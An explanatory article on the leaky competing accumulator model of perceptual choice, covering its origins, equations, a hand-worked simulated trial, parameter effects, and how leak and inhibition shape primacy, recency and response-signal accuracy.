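# The leaky competing accumulator: a model of human choice and its use as a simulated decision-maker in AI experiments

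## What is the leaky competing accumulator, and what was it built to explain?

The leaky competing accumulator (LCA) is a mathematical model of how a person chooses between options when the evidence is noisy and takes time to gather. The psychologists Marius Usher and James McClelland published it in 2001. The model keeps a running total of evidence, called an accumulator, for each option. Each total fades with time, reduces the others and fluctuates at random, and the person picks the option whose total wins. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the model to explain which option people choose, how long they take and how often they are wrong. Researchers have also run it as a program that makes choices in place of a human participant.

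Such a model has to explain how people perform standard laboratory tasks such as judging the direction of moving dots. A participant watches a cloud of dots on a screen. Some drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and the participant reports the common direction. The experimenter can make the task harder by lowering the fraction of dots that move together.

Each trial produces a choice, which may be an error, and a reaction time, measured from the appearance of the dots to the response. Part of that time, called the non-decision time, is spent taking in the display and moving a finger or an eye to respond. Reaction times vary a great deal even when the difficulty stays the same. Most cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow ones.

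People can answer faster if they accept more errors, or make fewer errors if they take longer. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006) point out in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* that this tradeoff makes almost any reaction-time experiment harder to interpret. When an experimenter changes the display to make the task harder, participants may simply change how much evidence they wait for before answering.

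There are two common ways to run the task. In a free-response task, participants answer whenever they are ready, so speed and accuracy both depend on how cautious they choose to be. In a response-signal task (also called interrogation), the experimenter decides when they answer. Gao, Tortell and McClelland (2011), in *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, gave a "go" cue at delays of up to two seconds after the stimulus appeared, and participants had 250 milliseconds to respond. At the shortest delay, participants missed this deadline on between 20 and 75 percent of trials. But the procedure lets the experimenter measure how accuracy changes with viewing time, largely without the influence of the participant's own caution, which a free-response task cannot do.

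### Adding up noisy samples

Recordings from monkeys suggest why looking longer helps. Neurons in the middle temporal area, a motion-sensitive part of the brain, each have a preferred direction and fire more on average when the dots move that way. Their firing also fluctuates from moment to moment, so a decision based on a single instant would often be wrong. Adding up the signal over time lets the fluctuations cancel.

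Statisticians had worked out the best way to do this adding long before anyone recorded from those neurons. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently developed the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for deciding between two hypotheses as data come in. Suppose that each glimpse of the dots gives a hint, "left" or "right", and that the hint is correct 60 percent of the time. A hint of "right" is then 1.5 times as likely if the dots are moving right as if they are moving left (0.6 against 0.4). Each hint of "right" therefore multiplies the odds in favor of right by 1.5, and each hint of "left" divides them by 1.5. A lead of two hints for right makes the odds 2.25 to 1, and a lead of six makes them about 11 to 1. An observer who wants odds of at least 10 to 1 should therefore stop as soon as one direction leads by six hints. Only the lead matters, so a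 tally of 26 to 20 is as convincing as a tally of 6 to 0.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for a given error rate, no other rule needs fewer samples on average. From the 1960s onwards, psychologists asked whether people do something similar. The models they built all assume that people add up evidence over time, that this process is noisy, and that people respond once there is enough evidence for one side. The models differ in what they assume people add up.

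### Race, diffusion and leaky diffusion

The race model has one accumulator for each option, and the accumulators don't affect each other. David LaBerge, A. R. Pike and Douglas Vickers published several versions in the 1960s and in 1970. In continuous time, each accumulator's total grows by the average strength of its own evidence plus some noise, and the first total to reach a threshold triggers its response.

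The example of the hints shows the weakness of this decision rule. If the race ends when either side has six hints, the final count may be 6 to 0, with odds of about 11 to 1, or 6 to 5, with odds of only 1.5 to 1. The observer responds in both cases and cannot wait for more evidence when the race is close. This weakness disappears in a response-signal task, because keeping the two totals separate does no harm if the observer names the larger one when the cue arrives.

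The drift-diffusion model keeps a single total, the difference between the evidence for one option and the evidence for the other. Its equation is:

dx = A dt + σ dW, with x = 0 at the start.

Here x is the running difference, positive when the evidence so far favours "right" and negative when it favours "left". Over a short interval dt, x changes by A dt on average. The drift rate A measures how strongly the stimulus favours one side, so it is large when many dots move together and close to zero when few do. The term σ dW is a random change with mean zero and variance σ² dt. In a free-response task, the person responds "right" when x reaches an upper bound z and "left" when it reaches −z. This is the limit of Wald's test as the samples become smaller and more frequent, and it is optimal in the same sense.

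When the dots move right, so that A is positive, the model has simple formulas for both of the quantities that an experimenter measures:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az/σ²))

mean decision time = (z/A) tanh(Az/σ²)

The trade-off between speed and accuracy follows directly. With A and σ set to 1 and the bounds at 1, the model errs on 12 percent of trials and takes 0.76 units of time on average. With the bounds at 2, it errs on fewer than 2 percent of trials but takes 1.93 units. Nearly all models of this family attribute the trade-off to changes in the distance between the starting point and the threshold. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) notes that several researchers now think other things change too, such as the strength of the sensory signal.

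The model also produces the long tail of slow responses. In its original form, it predicted that errors and correct responses would take equally long, which they rarely do. Roger Ratcliff addressed this in 1978 by letting the drift rate vary from trial to trial. Most errors then fall on trials where the drift is weak, and those trials are slow. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, credits this change with making the model useful to cognitive psychologists, both as a theory and as a tool for analysing data.

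Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend added a leak in 1993, as part of what they called decision field theory. They had in mind choices such as those between gambles, where there is nothing on a screen to perceive. In their account, attention wanders among the possible payoffs, each thought nudges a running preference, and older nudges may lose their force. With a single total for two options, the equation becomes:

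dx = (A − λx) dt + σ dW.

When λ is positive, the total x loses a fixed proportion of its value at each moment and settles around A/λ, where the loss cancels the gain. When λ is zero, the model is ordinary drift-diffusion. Busemeyer and Townsend also allowed λ to be negative, which makes the total move away from its starting point faster and faster. They proposed that rewards for correct answers would lower λ and punishments for errors would raise it.

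### Two open problems around 2000

Without Ratcliff's variable drift, the drift-diffusion model predicts that accuracy in a response-signal task will approach 100 percent as the observer is given more time, however weak the stimulus. The observer adds up evidence until the cue and then reports the sign of the total, x. After a time T, the average of x has grown in proportion to T, but the spread due to noise has grown only in proportion to the square root of T. With A and σ again at 1, the error rate is 16 percent at T = 1, about 2 percent at T = 4 and roughly one in a thousand at T = 9.

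People's accuracy instead rises quickly and then stops rising. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, five participants judged small shifts to the left or right in a static image. For roughly the first 0.3 seconds, their responses were unrelated to the direction of the shift. Their sensitivity then climbed and flattened well before the longest delay. Sensitivity here is the distance between the "left" and "right" distributions of evidence, in units of their standard deviation. For the largest shift, it flattened at between 1.9 and 3.2, values at which an unbiased observer would be right about 83 to 95 percent of the time. For the smallest shift, it flattened at between 0.35 and 0.76, or about 57 to 65 percent correct, not much better than guessing.

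A leak would explain the ceiling. If old evidence fades as new evidence arrives, the observer can use only a limited stretch of evidence. In the leaky equation above, accuracy can never exceed what a perfect integrator reaches after a time of 2/λ. With λ at 2, the error rate stays at or above 16 percent however long the observer looks.

The levelling-off could have causes other than a leak. One is Ratcliff's variable drift, in which the effective signal from a weak rightward stimulus differs from trial to trial and sometimes points left. On those trials, perfect addition makes the observer more and more certain of the wrong answer. People may also stop adding once they have enough evidence, then wait for the cue. Gao and colleagues, who favour the LCA, acknowledge that the drift-diffusion model with one or both of these additions has often fitted such data quite well. The levelling-off therefore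 gave Usher and McClelland a reason to propose a leaky process, but could not show that they were right.

The other problem was that the drift-diffusion model did not fit the activity of neurons. Its single quantity, x, can be positive or negative, but neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and the recordings did not show a single population tracking x. Michael Shadlen and William Newsome recorded from the lateral intraparietal area, which is involved in controlling eye movements, while monkeys judged moving dots and answered by looking at one of two targets. When the dots appeared, activity rose in the neurons for both targets, on average faster in those for the correct one. The moment when activity reached a fixed level predicted the response.

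This resembles a race model, with two accumulators and a threshold. But the race model leaves out the comparison between options that makes drift-diffusion efficient. It also leaves out the facts that neural activity decays without input and that populations of neurons inhibit one another. There was still no account of how separate populations with these properties could carry out something close to a subtraction.

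### The proposal of 2001

*The time course of perceptual choice*, by Usher and McClelland, builds leak and inhibition into the accumulators themselves. Each option has its own accumulator, which represents the activity of a population of neurons. The stimulus raises this activity, leak reduces it, the other accumulators inhibit it in proportion to their own activity, and noise disturbs it throughout. The activity cannot fall below zero. The response is determined by the first accumulator to reach the threshold in a free-response task, and by the most active accumulator at the time of the cue in a response-signal task.

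The suppression serves the same purpose as the subtraction. As one accumulator rises, it holds the other down, so the gap between them comes to reflect the difference in the evidence. The older models are special cases. Without leak or inhibition, the model is a race. When leak and inhibition are strong and equal, it closely approximates drift-diffusion, as Bogacz, Usher and colleagues (2012) explain in *Extending a biologically inspired model of choice*. When one is stronger than the other, whichever it is, accuracy levels off.

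Usher and McClelland wanted the model to explain much more than the dot task. They applied it to data from free-response and response-signal tasks, and to a new kind of experiment in which they controlled when the evidence for each option arrived. They also applied it to choices among many options, where reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of options (Hick's law), and to how earlier words and context affect recognition of a printed word.

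The LCA grew out of McClelland's two decades of work on connectionist networks, in which simple units excite and inhibit one another until one pattern of activity dominates. In 1981, he and David Rumelhart published the interactive activation model of reading, which used such a network to explain how context helps people perceive letters and how perception unfolds over time. In 1993, he set out a broader framework, GRAIN, for networks whose activity is graded and random. Holmes and Cohen (2014), in *Optimality and Some of Its Discontents*, place the LCA alongside this tradition and the related networks of Stephen Grossberg.

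By the end of the 1990s, connectionists and diffusion modellers were offering rival explanations of the same data. *Connectionist and Diffusion Models of Reaction Time* (Ratcliff, Van Zandt and McKoon, 1999) tested GRAIN and another network framework against Ratcliff's diffusion model, using both the choices and the reaction times from a single task. The LCA, published two years later, kept the leak, competition and noise of the earlier networks, but with as few as two accumulators it was small enough to analyse mathematically, like the diffusion model. The argument continued, and a quarter of a century later Krajbich still lists whether evidence leaks away among the field's open debates.

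The same features make the model attractive to researchers who need a simulated decision-maker to test a machine that learns to influence choices. The LCA's memory fades, so the timing of the machine's evidence matters as well as the amount. The LCA is also noisy, so the choice and its speed can vary even when the display is the same, and the machine cannot succeed by memorising a single response.

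## How does the model turn evidence into a choice and a reaction time?

For a choice between two options, the LCA consists of two equations, one for each accumulator:

dx1 = (I1 − k x1 − β x2) dt + σ dW1

dx2 = (I2 − k x2 − β x1) dt + σ dW2

Both accumulators start at zero when the evidence begins to arrive. Each equation gives the change in one accumulator over a short interval dt. The two equations have the same form and the same k, β and σ, so only the inputs can favour one option over the other.

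The input, I1 or I2, is the average push that the stimulus gives an accumulator. If the dots move to the right, the accumulator for "right" has the larger input.

The leak term, −k x1, removes a fixed proportion of the accumulator's total at each moment. With k at 10 per second, an accumulator with no input and no active rival would lose half its total in about 0.07 seconds. As in the leaky version of drift-diffusion, a rising accumulator eventually levels off, at I1/k if its rival is at zero.

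The inhibition term, −β x2, depends on how much the rival has accumulated, not on its input, so inhibition is absent at the start of a trial and grows as x2 grows. In *Disentangling Decision Models*, Teodorescu and Usher (2013) call this response competition and contrast it with input competition, in which the options' inputs reduce each other before the accumulators add them up.

The last term, σ dW1, is random noise, as in the drift-diffusion equation. The two accumulators have separate noise, so noise can raise one without raising the other.

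When an accumulator falls below zero, the model resets it to zero. This reflects the limits of real neurons and also prevents a losing option from helping the winner. If x2 were negative, the term −β x2 would be positive and would increase the winner's activity. This can seriously distort choices among many options. Zhang (2012), in *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making*, explains that accumulators for irrelevant options, which receive inhibition but no input, would fall below zero and boost the serious candidates without adding information. Usher and McClelland's original version let an accumulator go negative but treated it as zero when calculating its inhibition of the others. Bogacz and colleagues report that the simpler reset behaves very similarly.

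In a free-response task, the decision time is how long the first accumulator takes to reach the threshold Z, and the reaction time is the decision time plus the non-decision time. In a response-signal task, the model chooses the option whose accumulator is larger when the cue arrives, even if the difference is tiny. In a variant that Roger Ratcliff suggested, the threshold still applies before the cue, and an accumulator that reaches it early determines the choice. With more than two options, each option's accumulator has an equation of the same form, and the inhibition on it is β times the sum of the other accumulators' activations.

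### Simulating a trial

The LCA has no convenient formula for its full distribution of choices and reaction times, so researchers usually simulate a large number of trials and count what happens. The program for one trial is short:

1. Set x1 and x2 to zero and choose a time step Δt, such as 0.01 seconds.
2. Work out the average change in each accumulator, (I1 − k x1 − β x2) Δt and its mirror image. Use the old values of x1 and x2 in both.
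3. Draw two independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiply each by σ√Δt.
4. Add the average change and the noise to each accumulator. Replace any negative result with zero.
5. In a free-response task, stop if an accumulator has reached Z, and record the option and the time. In a response-signal task, stop at the cue and record the option with the larger total. Otherwise go back to step 2.
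6. In a free-response task, add the non-decision time.

The square root in step 3 is easy to get wrong. The average change is proportional to the length of the step, but the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to the square root of that length, because random changes partly cancel and their variances add. A second contains 100 steps of 0.01 seconds, so for the noise to have variance σ² after one second, each step must contribute a variance of σ²/100, or a standard deviation of σ/10, which is σ√0.01. With σ at 0.33, each step's noise has a standard deviation of 0.033, and 100 steps together have a standard deviation of 0.33. Steps of 0.001 seconds would each have a standard deviation of about 0.0104, and a thousand of them would again give 0.33. If the programmer multiplied the noise by Δt instead, the total noise would shrink as the steps became shorter, and the simulated person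 would make fewer errors for no psychological reason.

The step length also affects the recorded decision times. The program checks the accumulators only at the end of each step, so it misses a crossing if an accumulator passes the threshold and falls back within the step. As a result, it records some decisions too late. *Fast and accurate Monte Carlo sampling of first-passage times* shows that, in the drift-diffusion model, larger steps overestimate decision time by more. *The computations that support simple decision-making*, which also simulates diffusion models, partly corrects for this by subtracting half a step from the recorded time.

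Shorter steps take more computing time, mostly to generate the random numbers. Evans (2019), in *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making*, simulated 10,000 LCA trials of 200 steps each in 0.34 seconds, using the programming language C. Drawing the random numbers from a table prepared in advance cut this to 0.06 seconds. Evans's programs also limit the number of steps, because with some parameters an accumulator may take a very long time to reach the threshold.

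### One trial by hand

Bogacz and colleagues illustrate the model with inputs I1 = 4.41 and I2 = 3, k = β = 10, noise σ = 0.33 and Z = 0.4, in steps of 0.01 seconds. Option 1 is the correct answer because it has the larger input. The noise and the gap of 1.41 between the inputs match estimates from one participant's data.

In the first step both accumulators are at zero, so there is no leak or inhibition yet. The average changes are 4.41 × 0.01 = 0.0441 and 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. Suppose the random draws are 0.6 for option 1 and −1.4 for option 2. (All the draws in this example are made up.) Multiplying them by 0.033 gives 0.0198 and −0.0462. Accumulator 1 rises to 0.0639. Accumulator 2 would fall to −0.0162, so the model resets it to zero.

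In the second step, accumulator 1 changes on average by (4.41 − 10 × 0.0639 − 10 × 0) × 0.01 = 0.0377. Accumulator 2 changes on average by (3 − 10 × 0 − 10 × 0.0639) × 0.01 = 0.0236, less than in the first step because accumulator 1 now inhibits it. With draws of −0.3 and 0.8, the totals become 0.092 and 0.050. The table shows the next three steps.

| Step | Time (seconds) | Made-up draw 1 | Made-up draw 2 | x1 | x2 |
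|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.064 | 0 (reset from −0.016) |
| 2 | 0.02 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.092 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.158 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.04 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.192 | 0.088 |

If a response signal came now, the model would choose option 1, because 0.192 is larger than 0.088. In a free-response task, accumulation would continue, since neither total has reached the threshold of 0.4. Without further noise, accumulator 1 would reach it about a quarter of a second later, giving a decision time of roughly 0.3 seconds. Adding a non-decision time of 0.3 seconds, the value in the *Leaky Competing Accumulator* example for the software package SequentialSamplingModels, would bring the reaction time to about 0.6 seconds.

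By the fifth step the average changes have shrunk to 0.020 for option 1 and 0.005 for option 2, but the difference between them is still 0.014, the same as in the first step. Leak and inhibition are equal here, so each accumulator loses ten times the sum of the two totals, and this loss cancels when one accumulator's change is subtracted from the other's. The gap between the accumulators therefore adds up the difference in the evidence, as the single total in the drift-diffusion model does. The exception in this trial is the first step, where the reset to zero discarded 0.016 of evidence against option 2.

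### Changing one parameter at a time

Without noise, the equations have an exact solution, and with these values accumulator 1 reaches the threshold after 0.32 seconds on every trial. Noise spreads the decision times unevenly around roughly this value. It can shorten a decision by only a fraction of the 0.32 seconds, but it can also let the wrong accumulator build up, and the correct one must then overcome the inhibition before it can rise. This delay has no upper limit, so the distribution has a long right tail. The noise-free time differs from the average over noisy trials, but it is a convenient way to see what each parameter does.

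Lowering the threshold Z from 0.4 to 0.3 cuts the noise-free time from 0.32 to 0.17 seconds. Mean reaction time falls, the tail of the distribution shortens and errors become more common, because a smaller random fluctuation can now carry the wrong accumulator over the threshold. Bogacz and colleagues found an error rate of 10 percent at a threshold of 0.25 in a version of the model without the floor at zero.

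Raising the threshold has the opposite effects, up to a point. Once accumulator 2 has dropped to zero, accumulator 1 levels off at I1/k, which is 0.441. If the threshold is higher than this, the average input can't trigger a response on its own, and accumulator 1 reaches the threshold only when a random fluctuation is large enough. Such a fluctuation is about as likely in one moment as in the next, so some reaction times are very long and the distribution has a longer tail. The ordinary drift-diffusion model doesn't have this problem, because its total keeps rising as long as the evidence favours one side.

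In some versions, the threshold falls during the trial, so a simulated decision needs less evidence the longer it lasts. This makes very slow responses rarer. Sokolovič, Kukolja and Hofmann (2026) use a falling threshold in *A neurocognitive interactive activation model of semantic priming in lexical decisions*, which models how people judge whether a string of letters is a word.

Raising the correct accumulator's input, I1, from 4.41 to 5 shortens the noise-free time to 0.20 seconds. It also improves accuracy and shrinks the tail, because the correct accumulator pulls ahead before noise has had much time to affect the outcome. An experimenter has the same effect by strengthening the correct option to make the task easier.

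Raising the weaker input, I2, from 3 to 3.5 lengthens the time to 0.45 seconds and produces more errors and a longer tail. A race between independent accumulators does not show this slowdown. Teodorescu and Usher compare such a race to one between two runners who cannot affect each other. Replacing the slower runner with a better one can only improve the winning time, because the favourite runs as fast as before and the new rival sometimes wins when the favourite runs badly. The LCA is more like a race in which the runner behind can tug at the leader's shirt. A closer rival has more chance to do so, which makes the winning time worse.

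Lowering the leak, k, from 10 to 8 reduces the noise-free decision time to 0.22 seconds. Raising it to 12 makes accumulator 1 level off at about 0.37, below the threshold, so only noise can complete the decision. In a free-response task, more leak means slower responses and a longer tail of reaction times. With the threshold fixed, it also tends to mean fewer errors, because an early run of misleading noise fades before it can trigger a response, and the wrong accumulator levels off even further below the threshold than the right one.

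This benefit disappears in a response-signal task. The model cannot extend the trial to accumulate more evidence and replace what has leaked away, so raising the leak above the inhibition lowers accuracy. A higher leak can therefore make a simulated person look more forgetful in this task, even though it can make them look more careful when the model is free to keep accumulating evidence.

**Inhibition** is the hardest parameter to summarise because it both holds the accumulators down and widens the gap between them. Raising β from 10 to 13 speeds the noise-free decision slightly, to 0.28 seconds. Lowering it to 7 slows the decision to 0.50 seconds, since the accumulators separate more slowly. But removing inhibition altogether speeds the decision up again, to 0.24 seconds, because only its own leak holds accumulator 1 back. Accumulator 2 also rises more freely, and it settles at around 0.3,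 close enough to the threshold for favourable noise to push it across.

Around the balanced values, more inhibition gives faster responses and a shorter tail, but also more errors, because an accumulator that gets ahead by chance can suppress its rival. Sokolovič and colleagues describe the same pattern using the difference k − β, where positive values slow the decision and negative values speed it up. The sign of this difference also determines whether early or late evidence counts for more (see the next section). *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability* cites a suggestion that the LCA produces errors slower than correct responses only when inhibition dominates.

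More noise lowers accuracy in both kinds of task. In a free-response task it usually also makes responses faster, since a large fluctuation can carry an accumulator over the threshold early. The drift-diffusion formulas give an idea of the size of these effects. With a drift rate of 1 and bounds at ±2, doubling σ from 1 to 2 raises the error rate from just under 2 percent to 27 percent and cuts the mean decision time from 1.93 to 0.92. The standard deviation of the decision times falls by a smaller proportion, from 1.28 to 0.74, so the tail becomes longer relative to the typical response.

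In a response-signal task, the loss of accuracy is easy to calculate if leak and inhibition are equal and one ignores the floor. With the worked example's values and a cue after 0.1 seconds, the model is right on 83 percent of trials. Doubling the noise lowers this to 68 percent.

A constant non-decision time adds the same amount to every reaction time without changing the choices or the shape of the reaction-time distribution.

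### Why two strong options are faster than two weak ones

If both inputs in the worked example increase by 2, to 6.41 and 5, the difference between them is still 1.41. A model that depends only on the difference, such as the simple drift-diffusion model, therefore predicts no change. In the LCA, the noise-free decision time falls from 0.32 to 0.175 seconds.

The explanation lies in the sum of the two accumulators. Adding their equations shows that the sum grows at a rate of I1 + I2 and decays at a rate of (k + β) times its own value, so it settles around (I1 + I2)/(k + β). With k + β at 20, this level is 0.37 for inputs of 4.41 and 3, and 0.57 for inputs of 6.41 and 5. The sum gets most of the way to this level within a tenth of a second. After that, one accumulator can rise only as the other falls.

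The threshold, however, applies to a single accumulator, not to the gap between the two. If their values sum to 0.37, accumulator 1 must lead by 0.43 to reach the threshold of 0.4, but if they sum to 0.57, it needs a lead of only 0.23 (0.40 against 0.17). The lead grows at the same average rate of 1.41 per second in both cases, so the stronger pair reaches the threshold in little more than half the time. The start of the trial and the floor at zero change the exact figures slightly.

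The faster choices are less accurate, because noise can produce a lead of 0.23 in the wrong direction far more easily than one of 0.43. Strong inputs thus have much the same effect as a lower threshold, and don't make the two options any easier to tell apart.

Weak inputs cause the opposite problem. Bogacz and colleagues also simulated a pair with inputs of 2.41 and 1, which also differ by 1.41. Without noise, this pair could never trigger a response at a threshold of 0.4, because accumulator 1 levels off at 0.241. To get 10 percent errors from the version of the model without a floor, they had to set the threshold at 0.17 for this pair and 0.25 for the pair with inputs of 4.41 and 3. A person who adjusted the threshold in this way before each choice could hide much of the speed advantage of strong pairs, so an experiment has to mix strong and weak pairs unpredictably. Whether people really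 are faster with strong pairs is covered later, in the comparison with rival models.

The usual dot display can't test this because more motion to the right means less to the left, so the experimenter can't vary the evidence for each option separately. Teodorescu and Usher suggest showing two separate lines and asking which is closer to horizontal. The experimenter can then tilt each line independently, and can make both options strong or both weak.

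### Different letters, different scales

Papers on the LCA use different notation. Bogacz and colleagues write y for the accumulators, w for inhibition and c for noise. Zhang uses μ for the input, and Evans uses v for the input and b for the threshold. The letter λ needs particular care because its definition varies. Evans and SequentialSamplingModels use it for the leak. Here, as in Sokolovič and colleagues, it is leak minus inhibition. Zhang reverses the sign and defines it as inhibition minus leak.

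The same leak value can also mean different rates of decay, depending on whether the equation includes the time step. Teodorescu and Usher write the model as a change per step, with no Δt, and their leak lies between 0 and 1. A leak of 10 per second in steps of 0.01 seconds corresponds to 0.1 in their version. The example in SequentialSamplingModels also has a leak of 0.1, but its equation includes the time step, so the evidence would take about seven seconds to fade by half. Almost none of it would leak away during an ordinary laboratory decision.

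Researchers also cannot estimate the overall scale of the inputs, noise and threshold from choices and reaction times. If all three are doubled, both accumulators are twice as high at every moment, and the same one crosses the threshold at the same time. Researchers therefore have to fix one of these values to set the scale. Evans follows a convention that fixes the noise at 0.1. On that scale, the worked example would have inputs of 1.34 and 0.91 instead of 4.41 and 3, and a threshold of 0.12 instead of 0.4, with leak and inhibition unchanged.

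Usher and McClelland instead required the two inputs to add up to one. Heuer and Wühr (2026) start from the same rule in *Response Preparation and the Simon Effect*, which models how the position of a stimulus interferes with responses to its colour. The rule suits displays like the moving dots, in which one option gains what the other loses. Besides setting the scale, it gives two strong options the same inputs as two weak ones with the same difference between them, so the model can no longer predict that the strong pair will be faster.

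## What changes when inhibition is stronger than leak, or weaker?

In the worked example, leak and inhibition were equal, and the gap between the accumulators tracked the sum of the evidence almost without loss. If leak is stronger, old evidence fades from the gap and the choice depends mainly on the latest evidence. An early lead grows on its own when inhibition is stronger, so the choice depends mainly on the evidence that arrived first. Either imbalance makes the model less accurate when it has to answer on a cue.

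### The sum and the difference

The two LCA equations are hard to read because each accumulator depends on the other. Adding them, and then subtracting one from the other, gives two equations that can be solved separately. With S for the sum x1 + x2 and D for the difference x1 − x2, they are:

dS = (I1 + I2 − (k + β) S) dt + s dW

dD = (I1 − I2 − (k − β) D) dt + s dW′

The noise s is √2 times σ, because the variances of two independent disturbances add whether the disturbances are added or subtracted. In the worked example, s is 0.47.

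The sum always settles because k + β is positive. In the first 0.05 seconds, it covers 63 percent of the distance to its final level of 0.37.

How the gap between the two accumulators changes depends on the net leak, λ = k − β, where k is the strength of leak and β is the strength of inhibition. Suppose accumulator 1 is ahead by 0.1. Leak removes more from the larger total, which shrinks the lead at a rate of 0.1k. Accumulator 1 also inhibits its rival more than its rival inhibits it, which widens the lead at a rate of 0.1β. Together, these effects shrink the lead when leak is stronger and widen it when inhibition is stronger.

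If we write A for I1 − I2, this is the leaky drift-diffusion equation that Busemeyer and Townsend had proposed for a single total. Their λ could be negative, which in the LCA happens when inhibition is stronger than leak. Usher and McClelland pointed out the connection in *The time course of perceptual choice*. Bogacz and colleagues worked it out in detail in 2006. They also noted that k + β is never smaller than |k − β|, so the sum settles at least as fast as the difference develops.

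### Three simulated paths

In their 2012 chapter, Bogacz and colleagues plotted one simulated trial for each of three settings, with x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical. The inputs, noise and threshold are those of the worked example. Leak and inhibition always add to 20, so x1 + x2 behaves the same way in all three settings. Every path starts in the bottom left corner and heads up and to the right. When x1 + x2 nears 0.37, the path turns and then stays close to a diagonal line along which this sum is constant. Moving along the line changes only the difference between x1 and x2.

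With k = 13 and β = 7, the net leak λ is 6. The lead stops growing at A/λ, or 0.235, where the loss cancels the gain. Accumulator 1 is then at about 0.30 and accumulator 2 at about 0.07. The activations fluctuate around these values, and the model responds only when noise pushes accumulator 1 up to 0.4.

When inhibition and leak are both 10, the lead grows by 1.41 per second on average, without levelling off, until an accumulator reaches the threshold.

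With k = 7 and β = 13, the net leak is −6, and the lead grows faster the larger it is. Without noise, it reaches 0.19 after a tenth of a second, compared with 0.14 in the balanced model and 0.11 in the leaky one. The average change is still zero at one point, where accumulator 2 is ahead by 0.235, but the path tends to move away from this point instead of towards it. If noise pushes accumulator 2's lead beyond 0.235, that lead keeps growing on average, even though the evidence still favours option 1.

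The floor at zero makes such an error harder to undo. Once accumulator 1, the correct one, has dropped to zero, accumulator 2 settles around I2/k = 0.43 and inhibits accumulator 1 with a strength of 13 × 0.43 = 5.6. That exceeds accumulator 1's input of 4.41, so accumulator 1 stays near zero unless a large fluctuation raises it. In the balanced model, accumulator 2 would settle at 0.3 and its inhibition would be 3, which is less than accumulator 1's input, so accumulator 1 could recover without a large fluctuation.

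### Early and late evidence

A small piece of evidence that arrives at time u changes the difference by a small amount. From then on this amount shrinks at rate λ, or grows if λ is negative, whatever else arrives. When the model chooses at time T, the piece therefore counts with a weight of

exp(−λ(T − u)).

Late evidence gets more weight when the net leak λ is positive (psychologists call this recency), and early evidence gets more when λ is negative (primacy). When λ is zero, all evidence has a weight of 1.

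In a half-second trial with λ at 6, the last tenth of a second carries 47 percent of the total weight and the first tenth carries 4 percent. These percentages are reversed with λ at −6, and each tenth carries 20 percent with λ at zero. When net leak is negative, the earliest input carries the most weight because it has had the most time to grow, like the oldest deposit in an account that earns compound interest.

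The weights strongly affect the choice when the evidence changes during a trial. Suppose the evidence favours option 1 for a quarter of a second and then favours option 2 equally strongly for another quarter, with a difference of 1.41 between the inputs each time. If we ignore the floor, the model chooses option 2 on 85 percent of trials when λ is 6, option 1 on 85 percent when λ is −6, and each option half the time when λ is zero, although the total evidence is the same in all three cases. Usher and McClelland used this kind of switch to look for primacy and recency in people, as the next section describes.

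### Accuracy in a response-signal task

When the cue arrives at time T, the model chooses option 1 if D is positive. Without the floor, D has a normal distribution, so its average and variance are enough to calculate accuracy. With steady evidence, adding up the weighted pieces gives:

average of D = A (1 − exp(−λT)) / λ

variance of D = s² (1 − exp(−2λT)) / (2λ)

Accuracy depends on the average divided by the standard deviation, here called R. Because 1 − exp(−2λT) equals (1 − exp(−λT)) times (1 + exp(−λT)), most of the terms cancel, leaving:

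R = (A/s) √[(2/|λ|) tanh(|λ|T/2)]

The proportion of correct choices is the area under a standard normal curve to the left of R. Gao and colleagues measured sensitivity as the distance between the "left" and "right" distributions, which equals 2R.

At short viewing times, R is close to (A/s)√T, the value perfect addition would give, because there has been little time for leak or growth. At long viewing times, the tanh term approaches 1 and R levels off at (A/s)√(2/|λ|). The table applies the formula to the worked example, where A/s is 3.02.

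| Viewing time (seconds) | Correct with λ = 0 | Correct with λ = 6 or −6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 95% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 96% |
| 2 | over 99.99% | 96% |

The formula depends only on the size of λ, not its sign, so an excess of leak over inhibition limits accuracy exactly as much as an equal excess of inhibition over leak. This is because the two sets of weights are mirror images in time. A model with strong leak relies on roughly the last third of a second of evidence, and a model with strong inhibition on roughly the first third of a second. If the dots move with the same strength throughout, the two stretches are equally informative.

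When leak is stronger than inhibition, the average lead of one accumulator over the other and the spread of that lead across trials both stop growing. When inhibition is stronger, both keep growing at the same exponential rate, so trials that went wrong early stay wrong. The curve of accuracy against viewing time is the same in both cases, so an experimenter can't tell from it whether leak or inhibition made accuracy level off.

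A free-response task offers one way to tell whether leak or inhibition dominates. Bogacz and colleagues show that when leak dominates, raising the threshold can bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, although decisions become extremely slow. When inhibition dominates, the error rate never falls below the response-signal limit, about 4 percent here, however high the threshold. They suggest comparing people's error rates after a long wait for a cue with their error rates in a free-response task that strongly rewards accuracy. Similar rates would suggest that inhibition dominates, while fewer errors in the free-response task would suggest that leak does.

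### The balanced model as drift-diffusion

When λ is zero, the equation for the difference is the drift-diffusion equation, with s as the noise. The match is exact in a response-signal task without the floor, because the choice depends only on the sign of D. A free-response task first requires converting the threshold on a single accumulator into a bound on the difference.

Accumulator 1 equals half of S + D, so it reaches Z when D reaches 2Z − S. If the sum has already settled, the bound on the difference is:

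z = 2Z − (I1 + I2)/(k + β)

In the worked example, the bound is 0.43, the lead calculated earlier. The drift-diffusion formulas then give an error rate of 0.4 percent and a mean decision time of 0.30 seconds.

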